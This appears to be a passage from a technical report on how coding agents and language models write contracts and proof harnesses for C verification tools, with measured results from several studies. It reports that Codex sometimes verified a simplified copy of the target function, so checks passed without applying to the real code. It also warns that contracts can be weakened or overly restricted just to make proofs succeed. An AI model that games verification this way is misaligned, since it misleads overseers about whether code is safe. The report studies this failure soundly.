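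Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. In the same data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Reviewing alarms probably requires such people too, because a reviewer has to know whether a caller can pass zero. The short call chains in module-level analysis make that easier to determine.

A reviewer may still have to look beyond the new code to check an alarm. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is higher. Comments on human pull requests showed no clear difference. If reviewers seldom look at the surrounding code now, checking alarms that depend on other modules would add to their work.

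In open-source projects, it is less clear how carefully people review agents' code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, developers merged over half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as its author. For a proof, it seems safer to count the developer as the author and have someone else confirm each dismissed alarm.

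### How do developers respond to alarms?

The estimate assumes that people examine every alarm, but developers often ignore them. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2013 and found that false alarms and poorly presented warnings discouraged them from using static analysis. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues cite that study and Christakis and Bird's 2016 survey of Microsoft developers as evidence that developers find analysis burdensome when it is slow, raises many false alarms or causes much extra work. *Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (Erhard, Saan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar summary of such surveys, with slow runs and poor integration into daily work among the most common complaints.

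Developers may choose not to act on a warning even when it is correct. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) notes that the term "false alarm" also covers warnings developers choose not to act on, for instance because they concern style or obsolete code. In earlier studies that *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (2019) reviews, between 35% and 91% of warnings fell into this category. Developers also prefer warnings they know how to fix, according to research that *Sorald* (2021) cites.

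Google applies this broader meaning in its code review. Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that a check may appear there only if developers act on more than 90% of its warnings. Bosch's library would fall far short, because about 90% of its alarms led to no code change. Google's rule is meant to limit warnings to those worth a developer's attention, whereas a proof has to account for every operation that might fail.

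This difference also rules out a common way to save time, which is to review only the highest-ranked warnings. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* presents a method that ranks warnings by how likely developers are to act on them. The method found about 90% of the useful warnings after people had inspected only 20% to 30% of the total. With 600 alarms a week, that would reduce the work from 100 hours to between 20 and 30. This works well for a team that wants to find bugs, but a team that wants a proof still has over 400 alarms to settle.

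The timing of an alarm can matter more than its quality. Facebook's analyser, Infer, analyses functions separately, so it can check a change without reanalysing the whole program. Distefano and colleagues reported in 2019 that when Infer ran overnight and produced a list of problems to work through, developers fixed almost none of them. Developers fixed over 70% when Infer reported problems as comments during code review, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. During review, developers still have the code in mind and don't have to interrupt another task.

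Facebook used Infer to find bugs and did not try to prove their absence, so the 70% would not apply to a sound analyser. But the comparison supports running the analysis early, and is better evidence for this than the Toyota study that Bosch cites, because Facebook compared what developers did with the same kind of report at two different times.

Some of the old complaints have since become less serious. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues report that developers like the short runs of module-level analysis because they don't interrupt their work. Tencent requires analysis before it accepts a change, and people examine every alarm. False alarms remain a problem. Over three quarters of the Tencent alarms in Du and colleagues' cleaned data were false, and over 90% were false when they included the excluded records.

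The larger change is that the person who sees the alarm may not have written the code. Facebook's developers reviewed reports about their own recent work, but a developer who supervises an agent may be reading the function for the first time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

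*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), which shares an author with the 2013 interview study, provides stronger evidence from 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Reviewers there had more work because pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and because authors took less responsibility for AI-written code. Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up. Moving review work to an earlier stage was among the strategies they found most useful, and giving alarms to the agent before a person sees the code would do this.

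### Can the agent do the work itself?

An agent can respond to an alarm as soon as it appears and try again if the first attempt fails. If a module takes 48 seconds to analyse, the agent could get up to 75 results an hour, not counting editing time. Bosch's slowest module takes 789 seconds, so the agent could get only four. False alarms also don't make an agent lose patience, so Google's 10% limit is less relevant to it.

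The share of alarms that the agent would have to settle follows from the growth in volume. If the amount of code grows by a factor v and everything else stays the same, human work stays constant when the agent settles

1 − 1/v

of the alarms without anyone checking its answers. For 44% more code, that is 31% of the alarms. For eight times as much code, it is 87.5%. The first target looks modest, since the driver assistance alarms suggest that a few recurring causes can account for most of the total. The second would require the agent to deal with nearly all alarms, including those that depend on what other modules do.

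Meeting either target helps little if the agent's answers are wrong or people have to repeat its reasoning. Du and colleagues found that language models took between 2 and 110 seconds to classify an alarm, far less than a person, but sometimes dismissed real errors. A code change is easier to trust than a classification because the analyser can check it. Suppose the agent adds a two-line test for each of the 600 alarms in the driver assistance example. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the 1,200 new lines in six hours, compared with 100 hours to examine the alarms one by one. Deciding what the program should do when a test fails would take longer, especially in a braking controller, and the extra tests would make the program larger and slower.

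The claim that agents make the burden unmanageable is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is plausible for a team whose output grows eightfold, whose code resembles Bosch's cruise control and whose engineers examine every alarm themselves. At the cruise control rate, 80,000 lines a week would produce 2,000 alarms, which would take 333 hours to review even at ten minutes per alarm. A team that went from 10,000 lines a week to 44% more, with good contracts and alarms like those in braking, would spend under five hours a week on review.

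Researchers have measured how much code and review time grow when AI tools are used on real work, but apparently not what share of a sound analyser's alarms agents settle correctly. A company could measure this and the alarm rate, which is also unknown, in a trial of a few weeks. It would run the analyser on every module its agents finish, then record how many alarms remain after the agent responds and how long people spend on them.

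## Can agents write the contracts that a module proof needs?

In Bosch's cruise control, 13 contracts handwritten by experts removed far more alarms than 127 inferred ones. A module proof would therefore take much less expert work if agents could write such contracts. Researchers have tested this mainly with WP, the deductive verifier in Frama-C, rather than with Astrée. A language model writes the contracts and loop invariants, and WP tries to prove them. Researchers did not deliberately test agent-written code, so applying the results to it is an extrapolation.

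### Guess and check

Contracts for WP are comments in ACSL, a specification language for C. The example below is adapted from *A Tale of 1001 LoC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

```c
/*@ requires \valid_read(t + (0 .. n-1)); */
int find(const int *t, int n, int key) {
    int i = 0;
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i;
        loop assigns i; */
    while (i < n && t[i] != key)
        i++;
    return i;          /* n if the key is absent */
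}
```

The precondition states that the function may read all `n` elements of the array. Suppose the model proposes only this line. WP generates a logical formula stating that `t[i]` is safe, but an automatic solver fails to prove it. The formula treats the values of `t` and `n` before the loop and inside it as unrelated, because WP assumes that the loop may change them. The tool sends the formula back to the model, which adds `loop assigns i`, meaning that the loop changes nothing else. The invariant rules out a negative index, and the proof succeeds.

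A wrong guess usually fails in the same way. WP checks a postcondition against the function's body, and a loop invariant before the loop and after each pass. The tool must then delete whatever WP could not prove, because WP uses annotations as assumptions in other proofs. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of the loop invariant `false`. If the tool kept it, every statement about the loop body would follow from it, so WP would find no errors there even if some existed. As long as the tool discards unproved guesses, a wrong one wastes time but does not create a false proof.

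By contrast, WP assumes a precondition when it checks the function's body and checks the precondition at each call, as Bosch's harness does. If the analysed code never calls the function, the guessed precondition goes unchecked.

### Letting the alarms choose the contracts

A model that is not told what to prove often writes a contract that describes the function but does not help the proof. For a function that returns the absolute value of `x`, it may write that the result is `-x` for negative `x` and `x` otherwise. WP cannot prove this, because `-x` overflows when `x` is `INT_MIN`, the smallest integer. The useful contract is the precondition `x > INT_MIN`, which rules out the overflow and exposes any caller that passes `INT_MIN`.

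Wang and colleagues' tool, Preguss, therefore starts from possible runtime errors:

1. Eva, or a simpler Frama-C plug-in that raises more alarms, marks the operations that might fail.
2. Preguss creates a unit of work for each mark. The unit contains the function with the marked operation and the functions it calls directly. Each call also gets a unit, because the caller will have to satisfy the called function's precondition.
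3. Preguss works upwards from the functions that call no others. If WP cannot prove a condition, the model may add a precondition and loop invariants to the function itself, and postconditions to the functions it calls.
4. If two rounds of this are not enough, Preguss lists the condition as an open assumption for a person to examine, and continues as if it were true.

The model may not add preconditions to the called functions, for a reason that a small program shows:

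```c
int id(int x) { return x; }
void one(void)  { int x = id(1); 1 / x; }
void zero(void) { id(0); }
```

A model might make the division safe by requiring that the argument of `id` is never 0, but that precondition would cause a false alarm at the harmless call `id(0)`. The postcondition that `id` returns its argument also makes the division safe, without restricting callers.

Wang and colleagues measured how much work was left for experts on three programs by counting the annotations the experts had to add, correct or remove to complete the proof. They compared that count with the number of annotations in a fully manual proof.

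| Program | Lines | Annotations in the manual proof | Expert changes per run | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki encryption module | 544 | 111 | 8 to 15 | 88.9% |
| X.509 certificate policy module | 1,199 | 251 | 39 to 41 | 84.1% |
| Spacecraft control system | 1,280 | 225 | 34 to 59 | 80.6% |

Each run took less than three hours and cost less than $4 in model use. The two programs with more than a thousand lines had the smaller reductions. The figures count annotations rather than hours, and the annotations left for experts may be the hardest ones. The X.509 figure also looks too high, because the manual proof contained many unnecessary annotations. Preguss's proofs had at most 147 to 182 annotations once the experts had finished. Measured against those totals, the reduction would be at most about 75%.

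A good contract can also make a true alarm easier to understand. The spacecraft code contained six real errors, all reads of uninitialised memory. In one, a function filled an array from a hardware port and returned 1, but if the message had the wrong length, it returned 0 and left the array unfilled. The caller read the array without checking the result. Preguss's postcondition guaranteed a filled array only when the result was 1, which showed the experts why the proof of the caller failed.

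In the same program, the model required three array elements to be writable although the function only read them. This caused a false alarm because the array was constant. Experts could not complete the proof for a fourth program, the scheduler Atomthreads, within five working days because the scheduler manages linked lists.

### One agent per function

Preguss can strengthen the contracts of functions one call away, but cannot pass a request further down the call chain. It also has to finish the lower functions before it starts on their callers. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of the same researchers, removes both limits by giving each function its own agent.

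Only a function's own agent may change its contract. The agent reads the function and the contracts that other agents have published for the functions it calls. If a contract is missing, the agent assumes one based on the called function's code. It then runs WP, repairs its annotations, publishes its own contract and waits for messages. An update means that a called function has a new contract, so the agent must recheck its proof. A demand is a request for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition that a caller's proof needs.

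The contracts in the program below, which is adapted from the one Lin and colleagues use to explain the method, are compatible with each other. `\valid` means that the program may read and write the memory, and `\old` gives a value from before the call.

```c
/*@ requires \valid(v + p) && \valid(v + q);
    assigns  v[p], v[q];
    ensures  v[p] == \old(v[q]) && v[q] == \old(v[p]); */
void swap(int *v, int p, int q) {
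    int saved = v[q];
    v[q] = v[p];
    v[p] = saved;
}

/*@ requires n >= 0 && \valid(v + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  v[0 .. n-1];
    ensures  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n
               ==> v[k] == \old(v[n-1-k]); */
void reverse(int *v, int n) {
    for (int p = 0; p < n / 2; p++)   /* loop annotations omitted */
        swap(v, p, n - 1 - p);
}

int main(void) {
    int v[3] = {1, 2, 3};
    reverse(v, 3);
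    /*@ assert v[0] == 3 && v[1] == 2 && v[2] == 1; */
}
```

Agents that start at the same time will rarely write matching contracts. Lin and colleagues distinguish three ways the contracts can conflict.

**The called function's postcondition is too weak.** Suppose the agent for `reverse` publishes the postcondition `true`. This is valid, but it gives `main` no information about the array, so WP cannot prove the final assertion. The agent for `main` then demands a postcondition stating that the array is reversed. To prove that, the agent for `reverse` may need a stronger postcondition from `swap`, so one demand can lead to others further down the chain of calls.

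**The called function requires too much.** Suppose `swap` has the precondition `p >= q`. With three elements, `reverse` makes the single call `swap(v, 0, 2)`, which violates that precondition because 0 is less than 2. The agent for `reverse` asks for a weaker precondition. The body of `swap` works for any order of `p` and `q`, so its agent can drop the condition.

**The caller requires too little.** If `reverse` requires only `n >= 0`, WP cannot show that the elements passed to `swap` exist. Changing `swap` would not help, because it needs valid memory. The agent for `reverse` must add the missing requirement to its own contract, and its callers receive an update. The agent for `main` can satisfy the new requirement, since its array has three elements. If `main` had received the array from elsewhere, it would have had to pass the requirement further up.

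One repair can make another necessary. A function may be able to promise more only if it also requires more of its callers, and the added requirement may break a different caller's proof. The exchange ends when no messages remain or when the agents have used up their rounds, which were limited to 24 per agent in the main tests.

Demands matter most in programs with long chains of calls. When Lin and colleagues switched them off for two X.509 modules with chains of 8 and 10 calls, the share of contract conditions that WP could prove fell from 99.7% to 81% or 84%, depending on the model. Switching them off made little difference in four programs with shorter chains. With 32 agents working in parallel, the larger of the two modules took 21 minutes instead of 150. The first round was up to 19 times as fast, but resolving conflicts afterwards reduced the overall speedup to a factor of seven.

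This arrangement resembles how a team of coding agents writes modules in parallel. But VERDICT's agents base their assumed contracts partly on the code of the called functions. If the called module does not exist yet, a designer or another agent would have to specify its contract first.

### The X.509 parser

VERDICT's tests cover 15 programs with 7 to 210 functions. A goal is a condition that WP has to prove, and Lin and colleagues count two kinds. Runtime-error goals concern single operations, for example whether an array index is in range. Contract goals cover postconditions, loop annotations, lists of the memory a function may change, and preconditions at calls.

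The largest program parses X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It has 210 functions, chains of up to 16 calls and 20,423 lines after Frama-C processes it. The table gives averages over three runs with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Tool | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 min |
| Preguss | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 min |
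| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 min |

VERDICT took less than six hours and Preguss almost three days, but VERDICT's model costs were 2.7 times as high. With the model Sonnet 4.6, VERDICT proved 99.7% of the runtime-error goals and 91.5% of the contract goals in 516 minutes. Across all 15 programs, VERDICT with Opus proved 99.9% of the runtime-error goals and 94.5% of the contract goals, while Preguss proved 89.8% and 75.3%.

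Almost a tenth of the contract goals remained open, so proving 100% of the runtime-error goals did not complete the proof. For example, the earlier function `get_entry` reads a ten-element array. If its contract requires an index from 0 to 9, WP immediately proves the runtime-error goal for the array access. But WP must also prove, as a contract goal, that each caller passes a valid index. If that goal stays open, the program may still read outside the array, even though WP has proved every runtime-error goal. An unproved postcondition has a similar effect when a caller relies on it.

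Lin and colleagues define a runtime-error goal as discharged only when WP has also proved everything the goal depends on. If their figures follow this definition, the open contract goals do not affect the 100%. But they describe the measurement only as the share of goals that WP discharged, so it is unclear whether the figures follow the definition. Their guarantee covers functions whose agents have proved every condition and have no messages waiting. They report the share of such agents for six smaller programs, but not for the full parser.

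VERDICT proved every goal of both kinds with both models on seven of the 15 programs. The largest of the seven is an X.509 module with 1,635 lines. That size is a better measure of what agents can currently finish without help than the 20,423 lines, and it is close to the few thousand lines of a module in Bosch's shared library.

Even those proofs assume that the preconditions of the entry functions hold. Entry functions are the ones that no other analysed function calls. If a model gave every function the precondition `false`, WP would prove all goals of both kinds, but no real call could satisfy the contracts. Nothing suggests that VERDICT's agents did this, but someone must still read the entry functions' preconditions. A complete program may have a single entry function, while in a library every public function can be one.

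The choice of programs also favours a high score. Lin and colleagues left out Atomthreads because its linked lists need recursive definitions that these tools do not handle. People had already proved the X.509 parser free of runtime errors, so suitable contracts existed. An agent's new parser might contain real errors, which no contract can remove. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manual X.509 proof took five months and warns that models may have seen its published contracts during training.

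### Valid contracts that are too weak

A contract can pass every check and still be useless to a caller. For example, the postcondition `true` is valid for every function but gives the caller no information. WP can reject a false statement, but it can't determine what a future caller will need.

Ma and colleagues' tool, SpecSyn, tests the strength of a contract by changing the program. Suppose the last line of `swap` became `v[q] = saved`. The full contract would fail on this variant, because the function no longer exchanges the elements, but the postcondition `true` would still pass. SpecSyn creates many such variants and calculates

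r = (variants on which WP rejects the contract) / (all variants).

If r is below 0.75, the tool shows the model a variant that the contract did not reject and prompts it for a statement that would exclude that variant. This repeats for up to five rounds.

Three doctoral students wrote strong reference contracts for most of the 50 test files. Ma and colleagues measured each tool's precision, the share of its annotations that were correct, and its recall, the share of the reference annotations that its output covered. In other tests, they gave each tool 1,421 properties to prove, 544 of which concerned runtime errors. One of the tools was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could edit files and run Frama-C but had no special method for contracts.

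| Tool | Precision with GPT-5 | Recall with GPT-5 | All properties proved | Runtime-error properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 1,022 | 324 |
| Codex | 88% | 68% | 883 | 287 |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 510 | 337 |

Preguss has by far the lowest recall of the three, yet it proved the most runtime-error properties. A contract can rule out a division by zero without describing everything the function does. For a module proof, a short contract aimed at the alarms may be better than a full description, and it is quicker to review.

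The Codex setup is the closest to how a company would probably work, since the agent that writes the code could also write the contracts. Codex proved 53% of the runtime-error properties, compared with 62% for Preguss. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so a current agent might do considerably better.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. On the Contiki encryption module, Preguss proved 94.7% of its units in its developers' test, but 63% of the properties in SpecSyn's test and 54% of the runtime-error goals in VERDICT's. The tests used different models and did not count exactly the same conditions. Still, a company should expect its own results to differ from published ones by similar amounts.

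A contract can also be weak because it leaves out what a function writes. This omission hid a possible division by zero in the earlier `read_sensor` example. In ACSL, the `assigns` line lists the memory that a function may change. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) tested how well models write this line. Preguss's contracts passed all their checks for only 28 of 84 functions, and the others often failed because the `assigns` line was missing or incomplete.

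AutoFraming uses fixed rules to determine from the code which memory a function writes and which inputs affect the result. The model writes the rest of the contract and may not delete or weaken the lines these rules produce. With this method, 78 of the 84 functions passed. When the model received the same information but wrote those lines itself, 54 passed.

In one case, the rules correctly described the written memory as a single 16-byte block. One model kept that line and WP proved it at once, but another split the block into four pieces and WP timed out. If a program can compute an annotation reliably, there is little reason to have a model write it. The same applies to the ranges that Bosch's framework infers from Astrée's results.

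### Valid contracts that are too restrictive

When a proof fails, requiring more from the caller is often the easiest way to make it succeed. The function below is adapted from an example by Zhou and colleagues:

```c
int add_pair(const uint16_t *in, uint16_t count, uint16_t *out) {
    if (in == NULL || out == NULL || count < 2)
        return -1;
    *out = in[0];
    *out += in[1];
    return 0;
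}
```

A model wrote a contract that required a positive length and a non-null `in`, and WP proved it completely. But the function handles a length of 0 and a null `in` correctly by returning −1. A caller that relies on this behaviour would get a false alarm.

A contract for the same function can also permit too much. Suppose `in` contains 3 and 5, and the caller passes the address of the second element as `out`. The function overwrites the 5 with 3 before reading it, and stores 6 there instead of 8. Preguss's contract allowed this call. AutoFraming adds the requirement that the two memory areas do not overlap. No runtime error occurs whether or not they overlap, so a runtime-error proof does not need this requirement, which could cause extra alarms at callers. So whether a contract is too weak or too restrictive depends on what the proof is for.

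Arithmetic produces similar problems. In *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026), the same researchers asked a model for a contract for this function:

```c
int array_average(int a[], int size) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < size; ++i)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum / size;
}
```

Given only the code, the model wrote a contract that requires `size > 0`. This prevents division by zero, but nothing in the contract stops `sum` from overflowing. AutoACSL extracts the arithmetic and loop conditions from the program and lists them in the prompt. With that prompt, the model's contract also limits the element values.

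One natural limit is to require every element to be within `INT_MAX / size` of zero. No partial sum can then exceed `INT_MAX`, so the contract is valid. But it forbids an array with the elements 2,000,000,000 and −2,000,000,000, whose partial sums both fit in a 32-bit integer. The exact requirement, that every partial sum fits, is harder to write and harder to prove at each call.

In the AutoACSL study, Gemini 3 wrote contracts without syntax errors for 98% of 604 benchmark programs, and WP completely proved 96% of those contracts. Each program had only about 16 conditions to prove, and the study did not compare the contracts with reference ones. A complete proof shows that the code satisfies its contract, but the contract may still exclude calls that the program handles correctly.

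Fun2spec, an industrial tool that uses language models to write C++ contracts, reached an accuracy of 85% and found the strongest possible contract 60% of the time. Its developers have applied it to code bases with many millions of lines. At this accuracy, the contracts are useful as suggestions, but if an analyser put them into stubs without checking them, the remaining 15% could hide errors.

### Using the contracts with a module-level analyser

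Bosch's harness could play the role that WP plays in these tests. An agent would propose a contract, and Astrée would check it in the driver or at the calls. A wrong range for a return value would raise an alarm in the module that returns it. The Bosch paper describes no check for call sequences, so those would still need a separate review.

An agent might do well with the simple contracts that Astrée accepts, since they are shorter than most ACSL contracts and need no loop invariants, but no study has measured this. A reasonable test would be whether an agent can write contracts as effective as the experts' 13 for the cruise control system, which has 301 alarms after inference.

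Deductive verification could then handle some of the alarms that Astrée's contracts cannot express. In Bosch's braking system, the code divided by the difference between neighbouring table elements. ACSL can state that the elements of a table `x` with `n` entries always increase:

```c
/*@ requires \forall integer k;
      0 <= k < n-1 ==> x[k] < x[k+1]; */
```

If `i` lies between 0 and `n-2`, then `x[i+1]` is greater than `x[i]`, so the difference cannot be zero. WP would still have to prove at each call that the table increases. Floating-point tables might also be harder than integer ones. Wang and colleagues left floating-point alarms out of the spacecraft test because its developers considered them less important, so the published results contain little evidence on this.

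Running WP on everything would be slow. VERDICT took 22 minutes on the 1,635-line X.509 module, while Astrée took 48 seconds on the median cruise control module. It seems sensible to let the analyser clear the easy alarms first and use WP only for the rest.

People would mainly need to review the preconditions of a module's public functions. The tools check contracts between functions inside the module, so a mistake there normally causes a proof to fail. But a needless restriction on a public function can go unnoticed until another team calls it. For each precondition, the reviewer should check whether the function cannot handle the excluded values or the agent excluded them only to complete the proof.

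## What do cheaper bounded proofs give?

Bounded model checking usually doesn't need the invariants that WP needs to prove loops safe, because it examines only a limited number of passes through each loop. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models set up such checks for single components of C programs, for about $3 each. The result is usually weaker than a proof from WP or Astrée, and how much weaker depends on three choices made for each check.

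### Scope, loop limits and surroundings

The example below is adapted from the AutoSOUP paper.

```c
size_t get_record_count(void) { return count; }

void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; i++)      /* should be i < n */
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}

void caller(void) {
    uint8_t dst[10];
    process_record(dst);
}
```

With ten records, the loop runs eleven times and writes one byte past the end of the array. An engineer who wants to check `process_record` writes a unit proof, which settles three things. The scope is the set of functions whose real code the checker examines, here `process_record` and `handle_record`. The loop limit is the number of passes it follows, here 11. The environment model covers everything else. In this case, a harness supplies a ten-byte array, and a stub replaces `get_record_count`:

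```c
size_t get_record_count(void) {
    uint8_t ret;
    any_value(ret);
    assume(ret < 10);
    return ret;
}
```

The bounded model checker CBMC copies the loop body eleven times and translates the result into a logical formula. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the formula as

E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ).

E(τ) means that the loop limits and the environment model allow the execution τ, and P(τ) means that τ has the required property, such as staying inside the array. A solver searches for a τ that makes the whole formula true. If it finds one, the engineer gets a counterexample with concrete values. If none exists, every execution that the loop limits and the environment model allow has the property.

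With the stub above, `n` is at most 9 and the last write goes to `dst[9]`, so CBMC reports no error. If the assumption is `ret <= 10`, the solver finds the overflow at `n = 10` and `i = 10`, so the stub hid the error by excluding a single value. A loop limit of 10 would also hide it, even with the right assumption, because the overflow happens on the eleventh pass. Including the code that sets `count` in the analysis might make the assumption unnecessary, but the formula would be larger and harder to solve.

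Within its limits, the checker tracks values exactly. In the earlier loop that counts `a` and `b` up to 100, a bounded check with a limit of 101 finds that `b` ends at 100, so it avoids the false alarm that interval analysis raised at `1000 / b`.

### Unit proofs by hand

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote 73 unit proofs for components of four embedded operating systems. They started each proof with every loop limit at 1 and raised the limits until CBMC reached all the code. They then added assumptions to remove reported errors that the rest of the system could not cause.

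To test the proofs, one author put 89 known memory errors back into the code. The other authors wrote the proofs knowing which functions were faulty but not what the errors were. The proofs exposed 66 of the errors, or 74%. They exposed another eight after the researchers raised a limit or widened the scope, and missed ten because CBMC ran out of memory. The proofs also exposed 19 previously unknown errors.

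Four of those eight errors involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. One pass through the loop reaches the copying code, so the coverage rule gave no reason to raise the loop limit, but the overflow happens only after the buffer is full. Reaching every line is therefore weak evidence that the loop limits are high enough.

A proof took an average of 87 minutes to write according to the paper's abstract, or 82 according to its detailed results. The researchers timed only the last 21 proofs, after practising on 52, and excluded the initial setup of each operating system's build. The median proof took 72 minutes and covered 185 lines, a rate of about 1,200 lines in an eight-hour day. A new engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) needed a month for 1,500 lines, or about 75 a day. This sixteenfold difference probably overstates the method's benefit, because it compares a newcomer's whole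 month with uninterrupted work by people who had practised.

Even if each engineer covered 1,200 lines a day, about 17 engineers would have to write unit proofs full-time to keep up with the 100,000 lines a week assumed earlier for a group of agents. At the AWS rate, each week's code would take 67 person-months.

### How AutoSOUP makes the choices

AutoSOUP automates a similar procedure. A conventional program controls the work, gives a language model small tasks and checks the answers. For example, it checks that the proof still compiles and calls the intended function. There are three stages:

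1. AutoSOUP chooses the scope. It starts with the file that contains the target function, sets every loop limit to 1 and replaces functions from other files with stubs. Stubs that return numbers can return any value, and those that return pointers give valid ones. AutoSOUP can then add neighbouring files for as long as CBMC finishes within a set time and memory.
2. It raises the loop limits. If CBMC has not reached some memory access, the model works out whether a loop limit, a build setting or a stub is responsible, and repairs it. For loops that CBMC cut short, the model estimates how many passes could push a nearby access out of bounds.
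3. It refines the environment model. For each reported error, the model proposes a precondition that would remove it, then reads the code that calls the function. If every caller satisfies the precondition, AutoSOUP records it as an assumption. If a caller violates it without causing the error, the model loosens it. If a caller violates it and causes the error, AutoSOUP reports a real error.

After the second stage, an average of 413 out of 580 conditions held. After the third, 532 out of 539 did. (The paper's text gives 71% as the failure rate after the second stage, but according to its counts, 71% is the share that held.) Most of the reported errors therefore disappear because of assumptions, and the proof is valid only if those assumptions are true.

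In AutoSOUP, CBMC confirms that a precondition removes the error, but a language model decides whether the callers satisfy it. If the model is wrong about a caller, or the list of callers omits a call through a function pointer, the proof can hide an error, as `ret < 10` did. In Bosch's framework, the analyser itself checks each precondition at every call.

Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP on 57 functions in which they had recreated 60 known vulnerabilities. They compared it with Codex, which they gave the goal and the criteria for a good proof but no method. A proof is structurally valid if it compiles and checks the intended function. Sizes, times and costs are averages over successful runs.

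| | AutoSOUP, one file | AutoSOUP, with adjacent files | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structurally valid proofs | 93% | 89.5% | 31.6% |
| Known vulnerabilities exposed | 40 | 39 | 17 |
| Component size, lines | 126 | 419 | 133 |
| Lines CBMC reached | 109 | 147 | 58 |
| Time to write the proof | 130 min | 364 min | 10 min |
| Model cost | $3.00 | $5.90 | $0.80 |

Seeker, an older automatic verifier that applies a limit of 20 to every loop, exposed 25 of the vulnerabilities. It ran out of time on 23 of the 57 functions.

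For AutoSOUP with one file, the cost per thousand lines is

$3.00 × 1,000 / 126 ≈ $24,

and the time is 130 × 1,000 / 126 ≈ 1,030 minutes, or about 17 hours. At that rate, 100,000 lines a week would cost $2,400 and keep ten machines running day and night. Adding adjacent files seems to lower the cost to $14 per thousand lines, but much of the added code is never reached. Per thousand lines that CBMC reached, the cost rises from $28 to $40.

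People also have to review what AutoSOUP reports. On 84 randomly selected functions without recreated vulnerabilities, it reported 1.2 errors per component of 108 lines. That is about 11 per thousand lines, within the range of 2 to 25 alarms in Bosch's three car systems. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost two hours per thousand lines, which would probably cost more than the model. But when the researchers checked some of the possible vulnerabilities AutoSOUP had flagged, they confirmed 20 new ones that an outsider could trigger.

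All of these operating systems are established open-source projects. The experiment did not test whether code from agents needs more assumptions or higher loop limits.

### Why the general agent did worse

Codex finished 98% of its runs, but fewer than a third of its proofs were structurally valid. It often failed to compile the target function or to get a result from CBMC, so it wrote a simplified copy and verified that instead. A proof of the copy may be correct, but it does not apply to the code in the product.

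Codex missed 43 vulnerabilities. In 17 cases the check ran out of time or memory, and in 14 the environment model excluded the faulty state. Most of the others involved code that did not compile or a scope that was too narrow. AutoSOUP with one file missed 20, only one because the check ran out of time or memory and two because of wrong assumptions. Six of the 20 could not occur in the project because the callers or the default settings prevented them. Excluding those six, AutoSOUP exposed 40 of 54, or 74%. People who wrote proofs by hand exposed the same share of a related set of errors.

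CBMC's summary would not have revealed the problem with Codex's proofs. On average, it listed 465 of 468 conditions as verified, although CBMC had reached only 58 of 133 lines. CBMC counts a condition in code it never reaches as verified because nothing violates it. A company that lets agents write unit proofs should check automatically that each proof calls the real function and reaches most of its code.

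People make similar mistakes. In FreeRTOS, one of the four operating systems, an expert's proof fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so CBMC reached only 11% of the code. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 bounded checks from 24 open-source projects, nearly all apparently written by people. They found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, 34 of which still passed. One harness tested `addr != A || addr != B` to exclude certain addresses. Because `A` and `B` differ, this condition is always true, so the harness excluded every input.

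The comparison with Codex may also be out of date, because AutoSOUP used GPT-5.3-Codex and newer models are much stronger. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), a coding agent wrote complete harnesses for two widely used C projects, curl and libuv, without any harness code from developers. CBMC then detected all three violations in the case study, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

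Harnesses that must also describe a function's intended behaviour are harder to write. Intel's TDX firmware isolates virtual machines from their host computer, and engineers needed several months to write harnesses for 22 of its 109 interface functions. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware*, Wildberger (2026) had a small Gemini model write harnesses from the code and a 430-page specification. The harnesses compiled, but in the final experiment none led to a check that CBMC could run. In an earlier experiment, two of nine configurations each produced one check that ran, both for a function whose handwritten harness had been among the examples that shaped the model's instructions.

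*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) generates Rust harnesses from existing tests. The tool keeps each test's sequence of calls but replaces the constants with arbitrary values, so that Kani can check many inputs at once. It produced 294 harnesses that compiled, in an average of 145 seconds each, and these exposed six memory errors. Coding agents often write tests along with their code, so the method might suit them, but the harnesses cover only call sequences that already appear in a test.

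### How far the guarantee reaches

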